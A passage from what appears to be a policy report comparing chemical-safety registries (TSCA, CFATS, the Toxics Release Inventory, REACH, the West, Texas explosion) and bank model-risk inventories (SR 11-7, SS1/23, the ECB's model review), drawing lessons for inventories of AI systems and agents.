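Inventories can also include substances that are no longer in use. EPA had been adding substances to the national inventory since the 1970s, and when Congress amended TSCA in 2016, it told the agency to find out which were still in use. EPA asked companies what they had made or imported in the ten years before June 2016. In February 2019, it reported that 40,655 of the 86,228 substances were active. The other 53% had no recent maker or importer on record.

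The inventory records what companies may sell without going through EPA's review of new chemicals, so the inactive entries weren't false. But people often took it for a list of chemicals in use, which overstated the number in use by a factor of about two. Companies had no reason to tell EPA when they stopped making a chemical, so it took an act of Congress to correct this.

Plants must resubmit their risk management plans every five years or formally deregister, which gives EPA a way to remove old entries. In September 2005, EPA counted 1,516 overdue plants. Two and a half years later, the EPA Office of Inspector General found that 452 of these cases were still unresolved. Thirteen of the 452 plants were on EPA's list of high-risk plants, and the auditors found evidence that seven of those had closed. When one regional office sent formal letters to 373 overdue plants, about 130 of the letters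 came back undelivered.

The deadline at least produced a list of doubtful entries, which the TSCA inventory had lacked. EPA headquarters sent the list to its regional offices every month but had set no timetable for following up.

### How far would the cloud reach?

The best measurement of accuracy comes from CFATS. Sites with toxic chemicals had to report a "distance of concern", the radius within which a gas cloud could seriously injure or kill people after a short exposure. DHS used this distance to estimate how many people an attack might kill, and then to decide whether to class the site as high-risk and impose security requirements on it. Each site calculated the distance itself, using an online EPA tool.

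GAO randomly sampled 475 of the 36,811 sites that had reported since 2007. In that sample, 91 sites said they held toxic chemicals above the threshold. GAO recalculated the distance for each of the 91, using the chemical, amount and terrain the site had reported, and compared the result with the distance on the form. It concluded that more than 2,700 of about 6,400 sites, or 44%, had misreported.

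Those figures are cautious because GAO used the bottom of each statistical range. Its central estimates were 4,173 misreporting sites out of 7,749, or 54%. The sample was small, so the ranges are wide, from 2,798 to 5,822 for the number of misreporting sites.

At least 1,200 sites understated the distance, and the central estimate was 2,384. In GAO's example, a site with more than 200,000 pounds of ammonia reported 0.9 miles when the correct figure was at least 2.4. The danger zone is a circle, so its area depends on the square of the radius, and this site had left out six sevenths of it:

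(2.4 / 0.9)² ≈ 7.1

Much of the understatement may have occurred because EPA and DHS asked for nearly the same number. When a plant calculates the distance for its risk management plan, EPA lets it allow for dikes and enclosures that would hold back a spill. DHS told sites to ignore such barriers because a terrorist could get around them. A safety manager who copied the figure from the EPA plan would have given DHS too small a number. DHS officials told GAO that they did not check the distances because most sites would know the tool from their EPA reports, but that familiarity may have caused the errors.

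DHS verified the reports of sites it classed as high-risk, but a site that understated its distance might have avoided that class and therefore the check. AI inventories can have the same problem if a department's own description of its agent determines both the agent's risk class and whether anyone checks the description.

Few of the errors seem to have changed a site's class. DHS reran its classification with corrected distances and found one site in GAO's sample that might belong in the high-risk group. Scaled up, that suggests 85 misclassified sites, but because the estimate rests on one site, the range runs from 2 to 543. About 2,900 sites were classed as high-risk at the time. GAO could not check DHS's result because it had no access to the software.

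In October 2016, DHS stopped asking sites for the distance and began calculating it using the chemicals, amounts and storage conditions they reported. It also began having staff check nearly every report by hand. By February 2018, according to GAO's next review, staff had rejected 1,956 reports from 1,799 sites, mostly for common mistakes such as a wrong flammability rating. DHS also reassessed 158 sites that it had identified as having the potential to cause the greatest harm.

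Under the new system, 889 sites that DHS had previously passed over became high-risk, and 430 were no longer high-risk. These shifts don't measure the earlier errors, because DHS had also revised its method for judging risk and some sites had changed what they stored. A company could still copy part of this system for its AI inventory. Departments would report what data an agent reads and what it can do, and a central office would assign the risk class.

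### Can the digits show that someone made them up?

GAO could test the distances because the same form listed the inputs used to calculate them. The TRI usually gives only the result of a calculation, so checking it requires outside evidence. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) used two kinds.

In one check, researchers compared the emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA's air monitors measured. Large drops in reported emissions did not always come with similar drops in measured concentrations. A single mismatch proves little, because a monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and from plants that need not report, and the wind may blow a plant's emissions away from it. But if the reported cuts were generally real, concentrations should generally have fallen by a similar amount.

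The other test looked at the first digit of each number. In many collections of real quantities, far more numbers start with 1 than with 9. Benford's law gives the expected share for each first digit *d*:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Something that grows at a steady percentage rate spends much longer on numbers that start with 1 than on numbers that start with 9, because it has to double to get from 100 to 200 but grow only 11% to get from 900 to 1,000. Quantities that range from a few pounds to millions of pounds tend to follow the same pattern. People who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits too evenly.

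Suppose that an inspector has 90 emission reports, and that their authors invented them so evenly that each first digit appears ten times:

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share under Benford's law | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Expected among 90 reports | 27.1 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 8.7 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
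| Invented reports | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

To judge whether the gap is too big for chance, the inspector squares the difference between the expected and actual number for each digit, divides by the expected number, and adds up the nine results. The total, called the chi-squared statistic, is about 36 here. For data that followed Benford's law, it would exceed 15.5 only about one time in twenty.

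Data can depart from Benford's law for innocent reasons. For example, many plants may round their figures or use the same formula on similar amounts. Marchi and Hamilton therefore also looked at the monitors' readings. Where the first digits of the measured concentrations became steadily rarer from 1 to 9, they expected the reported emissions to show the same pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not, and Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals.

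The digit test cannot detect errors that change every number by the same proportion. If every plant reported exactly half of its true emissions, the first digits would still follow Benford's law. This matters for the TRI because many plants never measure their emissions. They multiply the amount of material they process by an "emission factor", a standard estimate of how much escapes. If an industry's factor is too low, all its reports will be too low, and the test will not detect the error. EPA's inspector general concluded in 2006 that such factors had significantly underestimated pollution in several industries.

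The test also doesn't identify which plant is at fault. An agency can use it to decide that the lead reports deserve an inspection, but someone still has to visit the plants.

### Four years of false alarm in Portland

In 2021 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica used TRI data to map cancer risk from industrial air pollution across the United States. One of the worst places on its first map was a neighborhood in Portland, Oregon, near a factory that makes parts for Boeing's airliners. The factory, which had elementary schools downwind, had reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016, 5,556 pounds in 2017, and similar amounts in each of the next two years. EPA assumes that about a fifth of the chromium from such plants is hexavalent, the form that causes cancer.

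The reporter who investigated interviewed 39 people, including workers at the factory, and none had heard of any increase. Boeing had told Oregon's regulator that it released 0.53 pounds of hexavalent chromium in 2016, while EPA's figure for 2017 worked out to 1,167 pounds. Oregon requires companies to submit the calculations behind their figures, and its engineers check them. Five air quality scientists reviewed Boeing's documents for ProPublica and supported the lower number.

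From 2016, Boeing's reports counted all the chromium in the materials it bought, because the company forgot to subtract what stayed on the aircraft or ended up in its filters. Boeing agreed to correct the reports after ProPublica asked about them.

EPA had noticed the figures earlier and asked the factory whether certain data were accurate. The factory, which was the source of the error, said that they were, and the agency seems to have accepted the answer. If EPA staff had checked Oregon's file, they would have found a number thousands of times smaller.

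ProPublica then tried to contact the 200 facilities that appeared to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that replied, 29% noted errors in their reports and 71% said their reports were correct. The 29% figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole TRI, because the reporters had picked the facilities with the most alarming numbers. A facility could get onto that list by mistakenly adding a zero to its emissions, while facilities that had reported too little would mostly have been missing from it. Those that replied also had a reason to look for overreporting, since correcting it could spare them bad publicity. Nobody verified the reports that the other 71% said were correct.

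A check of the Toxics Release Inventory's own data found errors that are harder to explain by selection. Plants that send waste to a public sewage works must report how much of each chemical the works will destroy and how much will escape. EPA supplies standard percentages, but plants may replace them if they have better information, and they don't have to give evidence. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that plants replaced the standard percentages for about 35% of transfers between 2014 and 2017, which lowered reported releases by a net 3.35 million pounds, or about 19%.

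Some of those edits were probably improvements. But the 2017 data contained more than 800 cases in which plants sent the same chemical to the same sewage works and reported different percentages escaping. One plant reported that 37% of its lead would escape, and another that all of it would. The works treats all the lead it receives in the same way, so at least one of the two was wrong. EPA could have found this contradiction without a site visit.

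### Dossiers with missing tests

Companies that register a substance under REACH must submit data on how it behaves in the body and the environment, with more data required at higher tonnages. They can avoid some animal tests by arguing that results for a similar chemical apply, or that nobody will be exposed. Before issuing a registration number, the European Chemicals Agency mainly checks that a dossier has something in each required field. Afterwards, it examines the quality of only a sample of dossiers.

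Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and the country's environment agency checked the dossiers for substances that companies make or import at more than 1,000 tonnes a year. About a third fell short on at least one required item. The scientists could not judge many others without closer study, because the companies had submitted arguments in place of tests. The registry could therefore list nearly every substance and still lack much of the safety information it was created to collect.

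An AI registry would face the same difficulty with any field that calls for judgment. Software can check that a company has filled in the "evidence of testing" field, but only someone who understands the system can tell whether the evidence is good.

### Ignorance, error and evasion

An entry may be missing or false because the company did not know the rule, tried to follow it and made a mistake, or meant to deceive. The evidence above rarely shows which, but some of it suggests one explanation over the others.

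Many of the 1,056 sites that reported to DHS only after it wrote to them probably did not know they had to report. They had already told EPA about their chemicals, which a company trying to hide them would be unlikely to do. EPA adopted an inexpensive remedy for this problem, suggested by its Office of Inspector General. Since the reports for 2016, the TRI's filing software has displayed a notice when a plant enters enough of a chemical that it may also need a risk management plan. In the first results, most plants that responded said they had already filed one.

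Honest error is the most likely explanation for Boeing, which gained nothing by wrongly reporting that it had polluted a suburb. It also fits many of the DHS distances. On GAO's central estimates, about 57% of the sites that got the distance wrong made it too short, so roughly four in ten made it too long and overstated their own danger. A company trying to avoid regulation would not do that. The distances that were too short are more ambiguous, because copying the EPA figure and deliberately understating the distance would look the same on the form.

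Evasion is the hardest to prove. The odd digits for lead and nitric acid could come from evasion or from careless guessing. ProPublica cites a report in The Intercept that several facilities revised their figures for ethylene oxide after EPA judged the gas to be 30 times more carcinogenic than it had thought. The facilities may have been hiding something, or may have checked an old estimate carefully for the first time because it had begun to matter.

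EPA's enforcement of the TRI gives a company that wants to evade it a reason to file a false estimate rather than no form at all. ProPublica found that when the agency penalizes a company over the TRI, it is almost always for failing to report and hardly ever for reporting the wrong amount. EPA can show that a form is missing by checking its own files, but it would usually need a measurement to show that an estimate is false, and it doesn't require most plants to take one.

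## Did chemical inventories help inspectors, emergency crews and the public?

Congress wanted the US chemical lists to serve fire crews, local planners, government inspectors and people who live near the plants, and these groups got very different benefits from them. A firefighter may need to know only that a warehouse holds ammonia, so a form that lists the wrong amount can still be useful. Even an accurate form may go unread.

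### Emergency crews

Fire crews who received the lists mostly found them useful. GAO's *Chemical Safety* (2002) reports interviews with 51 firefighters and emergency planners in ten communities. Those in eight of the communities considered the Tier II forms, the yearly reports of stored chemicals, adequate for their work. They used the forms to learn which chemicals a site held and where, and to estimate how a release would affect the surrounding area.

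The Tier II forms were also short enough to carry. Responders in five communities complained that they had more information than they could manage. In two of them, responders said a risk management plan was too big to take to a fire and that they had trouble finding the important facts in it. EPA had not designed the plans for that purpose. Responders in another community had found errors and outdated information in the Tier II forms.

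Almost 8,000 communities had a plant with a risk management plan, so ten of them can't represent the country. GAO also asked people whether the information was adequate, not whether it had helped at a fire.

On 17 April 2013, a fertilizer warehouse caught fire in West, Texas. Volunteer firefighters were fighting the fire when about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. The blast killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, and injured more than 260 people. The Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reported its findings in *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016).

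The company had told the fire department about the ammonium nitrate. Its Tier II reports listed ammonia every year from 2000 but listed ammonium nitrate, 80,000 to 120,000 pounds of it, only in 2012. Some of the firefighters who went to the fire knew the chemical was there but did not expect it to explode. They had drilled for an ammonia leak but not for an ammonium nitrate fire. The state's 349-page hazardous materials curriculum for firefighters mentioned ammonium nitrate twice and did not cover the danger of explosion.

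Nobody has shown that the entry was wrong, but its readers didn't know what the chemical could do in a fire. An AI inventory that names a model has the same weakness if its readers don't know how that model fails.

The county's emergency planners also received the company's reports, but they left the warehouse out of their plan. The law exempts fertilizer that a retailer holds for sale to the final customer, and the planners believed this covered the company because it sold mainly to local farmers. But the exemption does not affect the duty to plan for ammonia, and it does not cover chemicals that a company blends into its own fertilizer, as this one did for some orders.

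The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had no report from the company, which held about 60 times the amount of ammonium nitrate that required it to report under CFATS, the department's program for chemicals that terrorists might use. DHS learned of the site from the explosion. The Chemical Safety Board thinks a DHS visit might have led to safer storage, but that is uncertain because the program dealt with security. On two later visits to other sites, GAO's auditors watched DHS inspectors check fences and test key cards, which would not have made the wooden bins in West any safer. On one of those visits, however, the inspectors also confirmed that the local fire department had the site's emergency plan, and that might have helped in West.

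In 2018, five years after the explosion, GAO interviewed officials from 15 local emergency planning committees whose areas contained 373 of the sites that DHS classed as high-risk. Officials from 13 committees said they still had no access to DHS's data on these sites. Eleven did not know which local sites the program covered, and seven had not heard of the online portal through which DHS shared the data. Nationwide, city and county staff held 14 accounts that showed the names and amounts of chemicals at each site.

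Tier II forms could not fill the gap. GAO counted more than 200 chemicals that DHS tracked but that the Tier II rules may not cover, and estimated that 32% of high-risk sites held at least one of them. One is aluminum powder, which gives off flammable gas when it touches water, so spraying it with a hose would feed a fire. DHS had a good reason to keep its data from the public, since terrorists could use it to find explosives to steal, but that reason hardly applies to sharing the data with local fire chiefs.

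### Inspectors

CFATS was designed to use sites' own reports to direct inspections. Once a site was classed as high-risk based on its report, DHS approved a security plan for it and sent inspectors to check that the site was following the plan. Inspectors had carried out 3,553 of these inspections by May 2018. No DHS inspector went to the site in West, where the company had filed no report.

DHS did not know how much the inspections improved safety. It was developing a score for the security measures at each site, but GAO found that the score would not show whether a site had become less vulnerable to attack. DHS replied that quantifying vulnerability would be difficult and might burden companies.

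The agencies that dealt with accidents had less information. According to GAO's *Chemical Safety* (2014), neither EPA nor the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, required sites to report their ammonium nitrate. At least 1,300 sites in 47 states had reported it to DHS for security purposes, but nobody knew the national total. GAO's *Chemical Safety One Year After Explosion in West, TX* (2014) explains that DHS's count for Texas could also differ from state agencies' counts because each agency collected data for its own purposes. GAO urged OSHA to find high-risk sites and target them for inspection.

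OSHA responded in December 2014 by telling its inspectors what to check at sites with ammonium nitrate. The Chemical Safety Board pointed out that these instructions helped only when an inspector happened to visit such a site, and asked for a regional program with a set number of inspections each year.

Tier II reports could have supplied much of the missing list, but no federal agency holds them all. About 460,000 sites file them every year with state and local bodies. EPA's *Community Right-to-Know Reporting Requirements Under Sections 311 and 312* says that the agency neither collects the forms nor keeps a national database of them. Twenty-one states use their own software, and five still accept paper. Sites do not send EPA their initial lists of hazardous chemicals either, according to a 2026 filing by the agency. An inspector who wanted to find every large store of ammonium nitrate in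 the country would have to ask each state, and PBS's *Investigation reveals little oversight of U.S. chemical plants* reported that states had no duty to answer.

The arrangement suits the law's original purpose of helping each community prepare for its own accidents, since a fire chief in Ohio has no use for a list of tanks in Texas. But a federal inspector choosing which ten warehouses to visit could use such a list.

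When agencies did impose penalties, the reason was often a missing or faulty document. No agency seems to publish separate counts of penalties for failing to report and penalties for dangerous conditions. GAO's 2018 review found that DHS had issued five penalty orders against four high-risk sites since fiscal year 2015, totaling $38,691.88. Two were for failing to submit the initial report and three for failing to submit an acceptable security plan. In the same period, inspectors found two sites that had not put all their promised security measures in place, and both then did so. DHS officials said such cases were rare because they worked with companies to help them comply.

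EPA was slow to penalize false entries in the Toxics Release Inventory. In 2001, 15 years after Congress passed the reporting law, Catalytica Bay View, a California maker of drugs and pesticides, agreed to a $71,673 settlement. EPA's *EPCRA Enforcement Results* describes the settlement as one of the first in that region over data quality. EPA finalized 237 enforcement cases in fiscal year 2025 under its initiative to prevent chemical accidents, but these fall under several laws, and the total doesn't show how many concerned paperwork.

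A penalty for paperwork can make a site safer. EPA cited the company in West in 2006 because it had not resubmitted its risk management plan after a change of owner. The company then hired an insurer to write a full plan for its ammonia, including a review of what could go wrong and instructions for staff during a leak. But it did not have to do the same for ammonium nitrate, the chemical that later exploded, because EPA's list of substances that require a plan did not include it.

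### The public and the fall in toxic releases

People who live near the plants can look them up in the TRI, which EPA publishes. Reported releases fell quickly after the TRI began. Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, put the fall at 46% between 1988 and 1999, counting only chemicals that were on the list throughout. Most of it came early. Releases fell 37% by 1993, another 10% by 1998, and 4% in the final year:

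0.63 × 0.90 × 0.96 ≈ 0.54

It is hard to tell whether disclosure caused the fall in reported pollution, although some researchers have taken the fall as proof that it did. Large manufacturers all over the country had to start reporting to the TRI at the same time, and the TRI is the main measure of the fall because nobody had comparable earlier figures.

Part of the reported fall in releases may not be real. A plant has to report a chemical only if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. A factory that uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 1,000 could stop reporting by trimming its use to 9,900 pounds. The TRI would then show a drop from 1,000 pounds to nothing, although almost as much solvent would be escaping as before.

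Lori Snyder estimated the size of this effect in a paper in EPA's workshop collection *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004). Snyder used data from Massachusetts, which also requires plants to report how much of each chemical they use and asks those that stop reporting to explain why on the form. In the worst case, 40% of the state's reported decline came from plants that had dropped below the threshold. If the same were true nationally, a fall of 46% would shrink to about 28%. That is an upper limit from one state, so the true effect could be much smaller. The missing reports mattered as much for comparisons between plants. When Snyder sorted plants into four groups by how much they released, the missing reports could put them in the wrong group up to 45% of the time.

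Where releases really did fall, the decline had other causes too. The Clean Air Act of 1990 brought new controls on toxic air emissions, which fell 61% over the period. Three pulp and paper mills accounted for 40% of the decline in releases to water. Graham and Miller found that one had closed, one was running below capacity because demand had fallen, and one had installed equipment under a legal agreement with EPA. None of these changes is an obvious effect of publishing the numbers. In the mid-1990s, some plants sent more metal to landfill because a large recycling company had raised its prices. They switched back, or planned to, when prices came down.

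Plants also did much more to keep waste from escaping than to produce less of it. The toxic waste that manufacturers reported, including what they recycled or treated, rose 5% between 1991 and 1999. Since manufacturing output rose 48%, waste per unit of output fell by about 29%. But fewer than a quarter of plants reported any effort in 1999 to reduce waste at its source.

There is better evidence that investors paid attention to the list. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the TRI lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day in 1989 when EPA first released the figures, after adjusting for overall market movements. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell the most on that news later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. The figures had apparently told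 investors something new, and managers may have reacted to the loss. But the companies whose shares fell the most may also have had the most cheap cuts available, so they might have improved more than their rivals anyway.

Local pressure also seems to have mattered. In another paper from the EPA workshop, Kraft, Abel and Stephan studied 11,353 plants and compared, for each state, the number that reduced their releases between 1991 and 1997 with the number that increased them. The share of residents who belonged to conservation groups predicted this ratio better than the state's population, its pollution prevention laws or how liberal its policies were. The same factors explained almost none of the differences between states in how many plants produced less waste. This would fit pressure from neighbors who objected to releases, because a plant can reduce those by treating its waste without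 producing less of it. However, states with many conservationists may also enforce environmental rules more strictly, and a comparison of states can't fully separate the effect of enforcement from that of local pressure.

In a survey from the early 1990s, plant managers most often cited compliance with regulations and employee health as their reasons for cutting TRI releases. In another survey, more than half of corporate leaders said that pressure from community activists had affected what their companies did. Both can be true, because activists may occasionally win something while regulators set most of the agenda.

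Disclosure probably caused some of the decline, especially in the first five years, when many plants could make cheap changes, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

### Who received the list, in what form, and with what power

In 1988 an explosion at a construction site in Kansas City, Missouri, killed six firefighters who were putting out a fire in a trailer of blasting materials. The dispatcher had warned them that there were explosives on the site, but nobody told them what was in the trailer. City officials issued permits for blasting, but the city's fire code did not require the city engineer to tell the fire department about them. The city changed the rule immediately after the explosion. The city government already had the information and could easily have sent the fire department a copy.

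The TRI shows how much the form of a list can matter. EPA had been publishing the data for years when the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched a website called Scorecard in April 1998, at an initial cost of about $450,000. Users could type in their zip code, see their county's polluters ranked by size, and send a ready-written fax to a company's president. Graham and Miller report that the head of the chemical manufacturers' trade association soon warned members that they would have to make further cuts. Releases fell 4% between 1998 and 1999, twice the average rate of the previous five years, although one year's figure proves little. The public also has a right to see Tier II forms, but usually has to request them from a state or local body. In estimating paperwork costs, EPA assumes that such requests cover 1% of sites a year.

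Two other fires in Texas involved ammonium nitrate, the same fertilizer as in West, and killed nobody. At a plant in Bryan in 2009, firefighters learned that a welder had accidentally heated a bin of ammonium nitrate. They decided not to fight the fire, and the authorities evacuated more than 80,000 people. In Athens in 2014, the fire chief let a warehouse burn and cleared the streets around it. He had visited the warehouse several times and ordered the owner to fix hazards and keep a diesel tractor outside, because fuel can make ammonium nitrate more likely to explode.

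The chief in Athens could give those orders because the city had adopted a fire code. Texas had no statewide code, so most fire departments could not make a business change how it stored chemicals. Federal law let them ask to inspect any site that filed a Tier II form, but a firefighter who noticed wooden bins there could often only complain about them.

Inventories contributed little to either success. The crew in Bryan heard about the fertilizer on the day of the fire. Athens had the example of West, and a television reporter had already shown viewers that the local warehouse stored the same chemical. A list might have given either fire department the same information earlier, but both succeeded because somebody understood the danger and had the authority to keep people away.

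After the explosion in West, the Chemical Safety Board recommended that EPA explain to local officials how to use Tier II reports in training and drills (*West Fertilizer Explosion and Fire*). Many of those officials would have little time to follow the advice. EPA estimates that a small local committee spends 5.8 hours a year handling the forms, while a large one may spend three months. It assumes that 120 committees, fewer than 4% of the total, put considerable effort into organizing and checking the data.

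## What do banks' inventories of models show?

Bank supervision is a closer precedent for AI inventories than data protection or chemical safety, because banks' inventories list tools that make predictions and can be wrong. Banks use these models to decide who gets a loan, to spot money laundering and to work out how much capital they need. Supervisors use the word "model" more broadly than AI developers do, to include older statistical formulas as well as AI. Supervisors can ask for a bank's list and question the people named in it, and the largest US banks have examiners working on site all year.

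### The rules in the United States and Britain

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, SR 11-7. They asked each bank to keep a firm-wide inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired. The guidance shaped banks' practice for 15 years, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

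The agencies withdrew the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes keeping an inventory as "common industry practice" but does not require it. Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy, notes that the 2011 text had no size threshold, whereas the agencies expect the new one to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the new guidance, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

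The new guidance excludes generative AI and agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to work out their own controls for them. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of such AI.

In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence", the US administration's term for AI. The framework creates no requirements for banks. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank "may" support its governance with a complete inventory, whose entries could link each system's permitted uses to its owner, origin, autonomy and monitoring. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own questions for examining AI, according to Pape's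 *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

Britain has stricter expectations for fewer banks. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set them out in *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024. Each bank must make a named senior manager responsible for how it manages its models. The PRA made only small changes to these expectations in April 2026.

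| | United States, since April 2026 | United Kingdom, since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | Those with permission to calculate capital using their own models |
| What counts as a model | Complex statistical, economic or financial methods that produce numerical estimates | All types of model that inform business decisions, including purchased ones |
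| Inventory | Common practice | Expected |
| Generative AI and agents | Excluded | No exclusion; the rules apply regardless of technology |

### From identification to retirement

Suppose a bank's lending team builds a model that estimates how likely mortgage borrowers are to default. Under a typical system, it goes through six steps:

1. Someone recognizes that it meets the bank's definition of a model.
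2. The team enters it in the inventory with its purpose, an owner and a risk tier. In the US guidance, the risk depends on how complex the model is, how good its data are, how much business relies on it and what the bank uses it for. A model that sets capital for all mortgages would rank above one that decides who gets a leaflet.
3. Validators who did not build the model question its design and data, and compare its predictions with what happened. If it predicted that 2% of a group would default and 4% did, they may ask the team to recalibrate it.
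4. The bank approves the model, usually before anyone uses it. If the need is urgent, the bank may start early but limit how staff use it.
5. The team monitors the model, because a change in the housing market can spoil predictions that used to be good.
6. When the bank replaces the model, it records the retirement so that staff don't go on using the old version.

The US agencies call the validators' work "effective challenge". Validators need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. For example, a data scientist who finds a flaw but can't delay the launch lacks that standing.

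The inventory also lets a bank examine its models together. Twenty models that rely on the same house price forecast will all fail if it is wrong, and validating them one at a time would not reveal this.

### What supervisors found in the inventories

In October 2025, PRA staff met 21 firms to discuss AI and machine learning (PRA, 2025). The slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable*, describe some banks' inventories as inaccurate or missing information. Some banks had also broken their own rules on risk tiers. In the PRA's example, a bank's policy could rate every AI model as at least medium complexity while its inventory listed AI models as low.

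The slides don't give the number of banks with each fault, so they don't show how common the faults were. PRA staff could see that the inventory and the policy conflicted by comparing them, but they could not have learned from either document about a model that the bank had left out.

Heads of model risk from ten UK banks and building societies described similar problems that same month at a roundtable hosted by Oliver Wyman (2025), a consultancy that advises banks on model risk. The consultancy reported that early experiments with AI had exposed gaps in how banks classified, listed, monitored and validated models.

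PRA staff also doubted that banks checked AI models often enough. Many banks based the frequency of checks on a model's risk tier but set no numerical limits for acceptable performance. In their slides, the staff warned that six months between checks may be too long for a model that recalibrates itself. The inventory entry for such a model could become inaccurate before the next check.

### Two hundred inspections

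The European Central Bank (ECB) tested the models themselves. European banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, but only with a supervisor's permission. Between 2017 and 2019 the ECB ran 200 on-site investigations of approved models at 65 banks. The ECB's *FAQ on the Targeted Review of Internal Models* divides the investigations into 161 of credit risk, 31 of market risk and 8 of the risk that a trading partner fails to pay.

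The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports over 5,800 findings of shortcomings, including some from a separate review of general practices. About 30% of those from the on-site investigations were of high or very high severity. Investigators were especially critical of estimates of how much a bank loses when a borrower defaults. Of the investigations that examined these estimates for household and small-business loans, 95% produced at least one severe finding.

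Validation was another weak point. All eight investigations of trading-partner models produced at least one finding about validation or governance. How banks organized and carried out internal validation was also among the main sources of findings in the review of general practices.

The total can't be read as an error rate. Some findings arose because national supervisors had interpreted the rules differently, or because the rules had been unclear. The ECB also picked the most important credit models. It concluded that banks could keep using their models, with limits on some. Even so, supervisors had already approved these models, and banks were supposed to be validating them.

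The ECB followed up with 253 decisions, some of them still in preparation when it published the report, and 74% contained at least one limit on how a bank could use a model. Some limits barred a model from certain loans, while others made the bank raise its figures. Together with approved changes to models, the limits increased banks' risk-weighted assets, the total on which capital requirements are based, by about €275 billion, or 12% of the amount the investigated models covered. At the basic requirement of 8%, that comes to:

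€275 billion × 0.08 = €22 billion

Banks have to hold this capital against losses. It isn't a fine, but it costs them far more than the Department of Homeland Security's few small penalty orders cost chemical sites.

The ECB used the list to decide where to send its investigators, who found the flaws on site. Requiring permission probably also kept the list complete, because a bank can use a model to lower its capital requirement only if the supervisor knows about it. For most other models, teams have the opposite incentive, because leaving a model off the list spares them weeks of questions from validators.

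### Objections and replies

The expense is the most common complaint about model inventories, and most of it comes from validation. Imagine a bank with 1,000 models that validates each one every three years, with each validation taking one person eight weeks. If validators work 44 weeks a year, it needs about 61 of them:

1,000 × 8 ÷ 3 ÷ 44 ≈ 61

If the bank gives the full eight weeks only to the 200 riskiest models and one week to each of the others, it needs about 18:

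(200 × 8 + 800 × 1) ÷ 3 ÷ 44 ≈ 18

The figures are invented, but they show why supervisors let banks sort models into tiers. They also show why it matters if a bank puts AI models in the wrong tier, since each risky model in the low tier gets seven fewer weeks of scrutiny.

Validation also causes delays. At three roundtables in late 2025, some banks and insurers said that cautious risk staff and a shortage of AI skills could hold up new systems (Bank of England, 2026). Participants disagreed about whether the caution was excessive. Several called SS1/23 pragmatic, though they had a reason to soften criticism because they were speaking to their own supervisor.

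A second dispute is over what counts as a model. A narrower definition shortens the inventory, and a department can avoid validation by arguing that its tool is only a calculation. The US agencies narrowed their definition in 2026 to exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. Britain's regulator kept fixed quantitative methods within its policy despite industry objections, according to PwC's *PRA confirms model risk principles for banks*.

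Narrowing the definition of a model saves work on thousands of harmless spreadsheets, but it can also exclude dangerous tools. The OCC's own framework for agents notes that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. It therefore suggests classifying systems by what could go wrong, how much authority they have and how closely people watch them, rather than by technical sophistication.

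Critics can also point to losses at banks that had checked their models. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives traded by its investment office in London. That January, the bank's reviewers had approved a new model that roughly halved the office's measured risk. The bank's inquiry, published in 2013, found that staff ran the model by copying data between spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which halved the result.

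The bank knew about the model, and its independent reviewers had noticed that the manual process was prone to error and had asked the office to automate it, but nobody made sure that the office did. A better inventory would have helped only if it had shown the overdue request to someone who could stop the office using the model. The case is a strong argument against trusting a validated model without following up, but it doesn't show that banks would lose less if they stopped listing or validating models.

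Validators traditionally try to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, but several people at the Bank of England's roundtables said this approach would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread. They wanted more testing and monitoring, and limits on what the whole system can do. PRA staff have found that explanations can mislead even for simpler AI, because common techniques for identifying which inputs drove a prediction assume that the inputs are unrelated, which is rarely true of real data. In their slides, they suggest keeping a fallback model ready and, in extreme cases, a kill switch.

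Banks also buy models without receiving the code or the training data. Their validators can still compare a purchased model's predictions with what happened. This works for a model that predicts mortgage defaults, because the bank eventually sees which borrowers default. It is harder for an agent that writes letters to customers, because no later event shows whether a letter was right.

### What banks have that other organizations lack

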